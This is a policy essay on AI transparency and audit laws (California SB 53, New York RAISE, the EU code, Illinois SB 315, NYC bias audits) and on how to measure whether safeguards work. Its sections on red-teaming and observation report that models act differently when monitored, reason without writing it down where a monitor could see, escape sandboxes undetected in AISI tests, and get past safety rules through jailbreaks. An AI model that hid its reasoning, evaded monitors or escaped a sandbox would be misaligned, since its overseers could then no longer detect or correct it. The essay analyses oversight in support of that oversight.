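### From a research proposal to a legal duty

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. They wanted developers to release each trained model with a page or two on its intended uses, data and limits. The card would also break down the model's accuracy by group, because a system that recognises faces well on average may often fail on darker-skinned women. It was meant mainly for people deciding whether the model suited a particular job.

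Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, made the model card a standard part of a model's page. The leading developers expanded the format into system cards, which also report tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon.

California made this kind of document compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The vetoed bill would have required annual independent audits and a way to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 left both out, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the new approach "very light-touch".

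### What the laws require

The Californian law, which AGORA's database of AI legislation reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires two public documents. The first is a safety framework, which every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

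The second document is a transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet this legal requirement by including the information in a model card or system card.

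The large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The law lets each company set its own safety standard. It requires the company to describe its risk thresholds but does not set any, and the transparency report covers only the assessments that the company's framework calls for. As Kodama and Chen explain, the promises in a framework are legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

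The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act is weaker and mostly follows California's. According to Kodama and Chen, the two main differences are that New York requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

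The EU code of practice requires developers to disclose more, but less of it is public. A developer that signs the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report, which describes the model, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also include any reports by outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

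### How a document could reduce harm

Suppose a developer's tests turn up a sign of danger. Publishing a document about the model will prevent harm only if all of the following happen:

1. The document describes the danger accurately.
2. Someone outside the company reads it.
3. The reader can judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.
4. The reader can do something about it, such as choosing another model, imposing a penalty or changing a rule.

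If each of the four steps succeeds 60% of the time, the document leads to action on only 13% of such dangers (0.6^4). A company that expects critical readers may bypass some of these steps by fixing a problem before it publishes, but this still depends on those readers being able to spot the problem.

### Whether the documents are complete

The largest study of ordinary model cards, by Weixin Liang and colleagues in 2024, analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and the last two matter most to a user worried about safety. Most of these models came from small teams or individuals whom the new laws do not cover.

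The best source on the large companies is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data sources to usage policies. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

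| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own research on six | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the index's scores since 2024 overstates how much less the companies disclose, because the team rewrote many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. Method also contributed a lot to the earlier rise, since in 2024 the companies could earn points by disclosing facts to the index for the first time. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. Companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures whenever they like, which is an argument for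 a legal duty to disclose.

Most companies published the results of safety and capability tests, but the results were hard to use because few companies gave enough detail on their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability or good behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

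All these scores date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If the next edition keeps the same indicators, researchers could compare companies' scores from before and after the law. The companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others in 2025, but companies that were more open to begin with may have been more willing to sign.

### Whether outsiders can judge them

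The index measures how much a company discloses, so a company could score well with an inaccurate report. Checking a report's accuracy requires comparing it with the company's internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had an unusual opportunity to make that comparison in 2026.

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. They cover, among other things, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, since a model that helps build its successor leaves outsiders less time to notice a danger. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

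In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

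The public report understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its policy, based on what it expected from future models. The review may not have prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

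SB 53 would probably not have corrected the August wording. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose central estimate is just below two can defend the claim that it has not reached two. The law also gives no outsider the access that METR had, which included unreleased models' test scores, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers.

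METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years.

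Outside review can still improve a document. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. The updated review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response.

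The terms of a review affect how much it can reveal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions. But if companies can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be more favourable than the full set, and readers won't know how many are missing.

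### Who reads them and what readers can do

Some people read these documents closely. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the developers' cards into trading cards so people can compare models and look for gaps in the safety evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the 186-page August edition revealed a lot of new information that the company did not have to disclose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes one example, an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed by Anthropic, in the automated filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

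There are so few large developers that California's Office of Emergency Services can easily read every summary it receives. But it may not have staff who can judge a summary, especially one without the underlying data.

There is very little evidence that these documents change decisions. Liang and colleagues tested this for ordinary model cards by writing detailed ones for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none. Downloads then tended to rise moderately. A card may therefore influence which model people choose, but this doesn't show that anyone chose a safer one.

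No published study appears to have measured whether system cards or safety frameworks change the decisions of regulators or corporate buyers. The 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed do not answer this question, because the review covered people who build AI products and excluded research only on users. In a simple experiment, researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between two models, give a random half of them the system cards, and see whether that half more often picked the model with the better safety record.

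The clearest documented influence has been on legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a transparency bill in Congress. This shows that lawmakers used research on disclosure to write more disclosure rules, but not whether those rules prevent harm.

Regulators who read these reports also differ in their power to act on them. SB 53 does not let Californian officials stop a model's release, even if a transparency report convinces them that the model is dangerous. The state can penalise a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission is therefore more likely than California to act on a model report,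 provided it has people who can assess it.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 would object that this asks too much of the law, because its main purpose is to help governments learn enough to write better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, set out the law's underlying principle of "trust but verify". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

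The fullest version of the argument is *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It starts from the dilemma that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence. Public bodies then verify the claims, and legislators use the findings.

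Disclosure requirements are a good answer to the problem of lock-in. A legislature that doesn't know which tests work should hesitate to make any particular test compulsory, and companies that only have to describe their tests can still change them. Disclosure also takes fairly little extra work for companies that already write system cards. But the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law's benefit is limited to what it adds to that practice.

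Verification is the weak part. SB 53 dropped the audits in the earlier bill, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions and a requirement to disclose testing. Illinois has since added a compliance audit. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Its contributors know the system well, but some now have a stake in it. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

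Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information it produces. It is concerned that companies will file quarterly summaries as a formality even when nothing has changed.

### What would count as failure

If the purpose of a disclosure requirement is to learn, almost any result can look like a success. Informative reports would show that disclosure works, and legislators would conclude from empty ones that they need a stricter law. The requirement could therefore last indefinitely. The state can avoid this by deciding in advance what it wants to know and when it expects an answer.

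One test of confidential reporting is whether officials learn important facts before the public does. California could apply it to the confidential summaries Anthropic gave the state in the summer of 2026 about the risks of automated research. If the summaries made clear that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two, the state knew more than readers of the August report and could have acted sooner. If they repeated the public wording, the state learned nothing new from them on this point. Only officials can check this, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

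Incident reports under SB 53 may also miss important cases because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models probably did not qualify, though legislators would surely want to learn from a case like it. The definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also qualify, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

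From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents. A summary with few or no incidents would be weak evidence of how safe AI was in 2026 if the law did not require companies to report the July attack and others like it. The state could check how complete the summary was by listing the serious AI incidents that became public during the year and counting those that companies had reported to the office first.

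The last test is whether the documents affect a decision. Before the next round of reports, the state could list a few questions that matter for future rules, such as how often safeguards fail and how long companies take to notice. If after two years the reports were no more useful for answering any of these questions than press coverage and published research, the reporting requirement would have failed by its supporters' own standard, even if every company had filed on time.

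## Red-team attestations and compliance audits

A developer that has red-teamed its model can truthfully say so even if the testers found serious problems. Suppose, in an invented case, that a company pays outsiders to spend 100 hours trying to make a new model help with cyberattacks, and will release the model if they succeed no more than five times. Afterwards, the company or an auditor might make any of four statements:

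1. The test took place. The testers worked for 100 hours.
2. The model passed. The testers succeeded five times or fewer.
3. The developer followed its own plan. It had promised to run this test before every release and to act on the result, and it did both.
4. The safeguards work. Criminals who use the released model do much less damage than they would if it had no safeguards.

A company's records can usually show whether it ran a red-team test, whether the model passed and whether the company followed its testing plan, but not whether the safeguards work. The testers may have worked for 100 hours and gotten past the safeguards fifty times. The model may have passed one test while the company skipped a second that its plan also called for. And a company may follow its plan completely even though the plan's tests miss the methods criminals use.

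| Rule | What it obtains | Who makes the statement |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Which tests took place, with a summary of the results | The developer |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Whether the developer followed its plan | An outside auditor |
| EU code of practice | Test results, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Outside evaluators for the tests, with exceptions; the developer for the argument |
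| US federal review (voluntary) | A test by the government before release | Government evaluators |
| New York City's law on hiring software | A test for bias, with the result | An outside auditor |

In California and New York, a model passes if it stays within limits that its developer chose. The EU code comes closest to assessing whether the safeguards work, but the developer itself makes the case that they are good enough. The American rules do not require anyone outside the company to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The voluntary accord of September 2026 and the draft federal bill both call for audits, and what those audits establish will depend on the auditors' instructions.

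### How a red-team result goes out of date

A red-team result describes one version of a model, attacked by particular people with the methods and time they had. The model usually changes before the attackers or their methods do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results from trying the same set of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules, on GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests for help with cyberattacks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

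The newer model had also become much better at the attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of its cyber abilities, the success rate on real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones. Anyone who relied on the old model's results would have expected the new one to refuse too little and underestimated the harm it could do when it didn't refuse.

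Developers can re-test each new model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. This catches old weaknesses that come back, but not new ones.

The result also depends on how long the testers keep trying. The UK's AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across different kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still bypass every system it tested in some way. A team that stopped after an hour would probably have found no universal jailbreak in the newer model, and could honestly have attested to that.

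Those figures measure the testers' effort. There is less direct evidence on how quickly their methods improve. However, OpenAI now uses intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, and a computer can try far more attacks than a person can write. Testers could measure the improvement by attacking an old, unchanged model again with their current methods, for the same amount of time as before. Any increase in successful attacks would then come from the methods.

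### Tests that became too easy

A fixed test stops being informative once every new model gets the same result. This has happened to the simulated company networks AISI uses to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

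The two results came less than eight months apart. AISI had expected the harder network to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

The result does not show these models could break into any company. As Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have produced better results.

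AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and an official who wanted to know whether the safeguards in the public versions work would need a different test. If a legislature had made the April network its legal test of dangerous cyber ability, developers would still have to run it, but it would probably no longer distinguish the newest models from much weaker ones.

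### Models that behave differently under observation

A test result is also misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The evidence for this was limited at the end of 2025. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report which found that models could do badly on a test when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

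AISI's newer findings are more worrying. Its latest study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models in the study sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

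One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. That works less well if the monitored model can do the hard part of a task without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

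In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs, assuming it refused equally often in every sandbox. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

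A monitoring system's certificate can go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because the next model may be harder to catch. Auditors who examine the models themselves face the same difficulty. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* includes pre-release audits among the forms of oversight that could degrade as models improve. It summarizes a May 2026 report that draws on 25 expert interviews.

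### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of companies that develop advanced AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits apply to practically the same large developers as the laws in California and New York, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

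The duty to publish a safety framework and the duty to have an audit both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before its audit duty starts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the process, which the company repeats every year:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor with access to technical experts in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
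2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor reads the material on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do the job.
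4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Only the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law. Latham & Watkins give the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed penalises a developer for skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework, but not for ineffective safeguards. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation would probably be a stronger reason to comply.

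### Whether the auditor judges the plan itself

The Illinois statute requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section deals mostly with writing a framework, following it and publishing documents. The auditor has to judge whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Some descriptions make the audit sound broader, such as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which calls it a requirement for "safety audits of frontier AI models".

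The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release and how it uses outsiders to assess their effectiveness. If a framework says that a committee will review the safeguards, the auditor can check that the committee met and that the developer acted on its decision. The law does not tell the auditor to check whether the committee was right. Even the auditor's recommendations must be about how the developer can better ensure compliance.

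An auditor might still find out that a safeguard has failed. The same section of the Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as California does. If a company's own tests showed that a filter had stopped working while the company said on its website that it still worked, the auditor could report a violation. But the auditor does not have to run any tests, and the ban has the same good-faith exemption as California's.

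A developer could also make the audit more informative by committing to specific test results in its framework. For example, it could commit not to release a model until outside testers had searched for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An auditor who verified this would also be checking how well the safeguard had withstood attack. The Act does not require such commitments, and a company that makes them gives its auditor more ways to find a violation.

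Reporting safety incidents is an important duty, but the auditor does not have to check whether the company did it, because the reporting rules are in a different section of the Act.

### The case for compliance audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from transparency to verification. California can already penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but officials may never hear about the violation. Illinois will require an auditor with access to internal records to look for violations and describe them in a report that goes to the attorney general.

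This should make it harder for a company to drop a promised test when it is rushing to release a model. It may also uncover mistakes the company doesn't know about. Anthropic, for instance, took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor might have found the gap sooner by comparing the company's plan with its records.

The argument against requiring any particular test also applies to audits. An auditor who had to judge whether a plan was adequate would need a standard, and companies would design their safeguards to meet it even if it was wrong.

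### How a clean audit can mislead

The main objection to these audits is that an auditor can certify a plan that does not work, a case of means–ends decoupling. Suppose a framework requires a test that catches 60% of dangerous behaviour in 2028 but only 10% in 2030, because newer models recognise the test. If the developer runs it before every release, the auditor will report full compliance in both years. The report may do harm if customers or legislators take it as evidence that the model is safe.

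Audits give developers another reason to promise less in their frameworks. A developer that promises to run a particular test and stay below a particular score can fail its audit, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly fail. The state could discourage vague promises by publishing examples of good frameworks.

The auditors may not be very independent, either. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to lack AI safety expertise and AI safety researchers tend to lack formal audit experience. There are also so few large developers that an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its business. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor the following year.

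These objections mean that a clean report shouldn't be treated as proof of safety, but they don't make the audit worthless. A developer that ignores a good plan is also dangerous, and somebody has to check for that. The greater concern is what happens if the audits achieve little. The state's emergency management agency must report every year from 1 January 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act, but its first report will have at most one year of audits to draw on.

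The Act also makes the audit hard to replace. A developer can comply by following a federal law that the agency has designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires third-party audits that are at least as strict. If Congress adopted a more effective control without such audits, such as continuous testing by a government laboratory, developers would still need the audits in Illinois. Licensed verification bodies, which would judge whether a developer had met a safety goal, are one possible alternative to the audits.

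### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of AI software that helps employers choose whom to hire since July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish the report and notify applicants.

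The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for further investigation. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a poor result does not have to fix the software.

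For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

The study does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have emailed their notices or published their reports where the students did not find them. Employers could also decide that the law did not apply to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two companies used identical software, only one might need an audit, depending on how each described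 its hiring process. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because outsiders could not tell whether a missing audit was a violation.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them showed ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. The penalty for a missing audit could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a bad audit might help the plaintiffs. The published audits may also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

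Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives some of the figures:

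- The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17.
- The department received two complaints in two years.
- The city routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls correctly.

The department depended on complaints, but according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, job applicants often do not know that an employer is using AI to screen them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should lead to more audits, but neither the study nor the comptroller's figures show whether the law has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* argues that the missing information made this impossible to determine.

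Illinois will probably avoid much of this trouble. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave companies less room to decide that the law does not apply to them. Large developers will have to register with the state every year from 2027, and there are few of them, so officials will easily notice a missing audit. But Illinois has not set a minimum result for the audits either.

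## How to measure whether a control works

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the controls against it work. Suppose a certain kind of AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a control cuts that to 1%. A decade without a disaster is 90% likely with the control and 82% likely without it, so such a decade hardly helps anyone judge the control. A regulator who relied on the record alone would need almost 150 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below 2%.

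Testers therefore have to study more common events, such as attempts to open an account under a false name or to get a dangerous answer from a model. They can use these attempts to estimate the blocking rate, one of the three factors in the formula for efficacy. Coverage and displacement depend on what attackers do elsewhere, so measuring them requires other methods.

### Fake customers and planted cases

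In mystery shopping, testers pose as customers and record how a firm treats them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in their shell-company experiment, assigning customer profiles to firms at random. They sorted the responses into five groups: no reply, a refusal, a demand for certified documents, a demand for uncertified ones, and an offer that required no documents. They then calculated the Dodgy Shopping Count, which is the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an anonymous company. If 5% of approaches succeed, the count is 20. The count is more informative than a compliance rate because it measures how much work a criminal has to do.

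A regulator could use the same method on AI providers by having testers apply for restricted cyber abilities under false identities. The test would show how staff and software respond when the staff don't know anyone is watching, but not whether the provider catches the impostor later. It also involves deceiving people. Findley and colleagues justified this by arguing that the burden on firms was low, nobody suffered harm, no other method would work and the benefits were large. Testers would also need legal permission to use any forged passports.

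Planted test cases work better for a control that searches ordinary activity for misuse. A provider's records list the misuse its monitoring caught, but not the misuse it missed. If testers secretly set up 50 small networks of fraudulent accounts and the provider finds 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a test of this kind for companies that make DNA to order. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes sending orders through the companies' usual channels in 2024 and 2025, varying both the customer and the riskiness of the sequence. Varying both lets testers tell whether a company missed a dangerous sequence or a suspicious customer. Testers should also plant harmless orders, because a company that refused every order would catch all the dangerous ones. The main weakness of such tests is that testers can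 only plant dangers they have thought of.

### What a clean result proves

A control can pass every test and still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests. The table gives the failure rate at which a control would still have a 5% chance of passing every test, which is the usual 95% confidence limit.

| Tests, all passed | The true failure rate could be as high as |
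|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

With more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. One failure in 60 tests raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Comparing two controls takes more trials. Suppose one blocks 90% of attempts and the other 80%. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

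(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So the tester needs about 200 trials per group, and telling 90% from 85% would take nearly 700. If a study with 20 trials per group finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

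All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. A determined attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next request. Once a method works, the attacker can repeat it and share it, so a filter that blocked 300 attempts in a row may fail on nearly every attempt after that.

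Testers also repeat themselves. Suppose ten people make 30 attempts each and none succeeds. If the results of each person's attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5)). The true failure rate could then plausibly be as high as about 14%, rather than 1%.

### Attacks with a fixed budget

Against an adaptive attacker, a better measure is how much work it takes to get past the control. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how a developer could estimate this. They follow guidance that AISI published in 2025, which asks developers to specify the attacker and the harm, describe the safeguards, plan and run an evaluation, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their method has four main steps:

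1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would want.
2. Testers try to get the model to fulfil the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the model would be without safeguards, and plots each tester's progress against the hours spent.
3. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but adds time to their score instead of closing the account. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check.
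4. The developer estimates how many would-be attackers would give up rather than spend that much time.

Testing the identity check separately shows how much it contributes. Suppose a tester needs ten hours to get the answers and would have been banned three times, needing a new account each time. If each new account takes five hours to obtain, the total is 25 hours. If the provider dropped the identity check and a new account took ten minutes, the total would be 10.5 hours.

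The last step is to convert hours into an estimate of risk. In this simplified, made-up example, 10,000 people want to carry out an attack, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

| | Hours an attack takes | People willing to spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 400 | 200 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 250 | 600 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 350 | 300 |

Without safeguards, the assistant leads to 400 extra attempts. With them it leads to 100, so the safeguards prevent 75% of the extra harm.

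This is close to a direct measure of efficacy, but experts have to partly guess how many people are willing to spend a given time. The example in the paper covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the result would not apply to a government or a criminal organisation. Clymer and colleagues also list assumptions the developer has to defend. Testers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The second assumption is harder to make given recent evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

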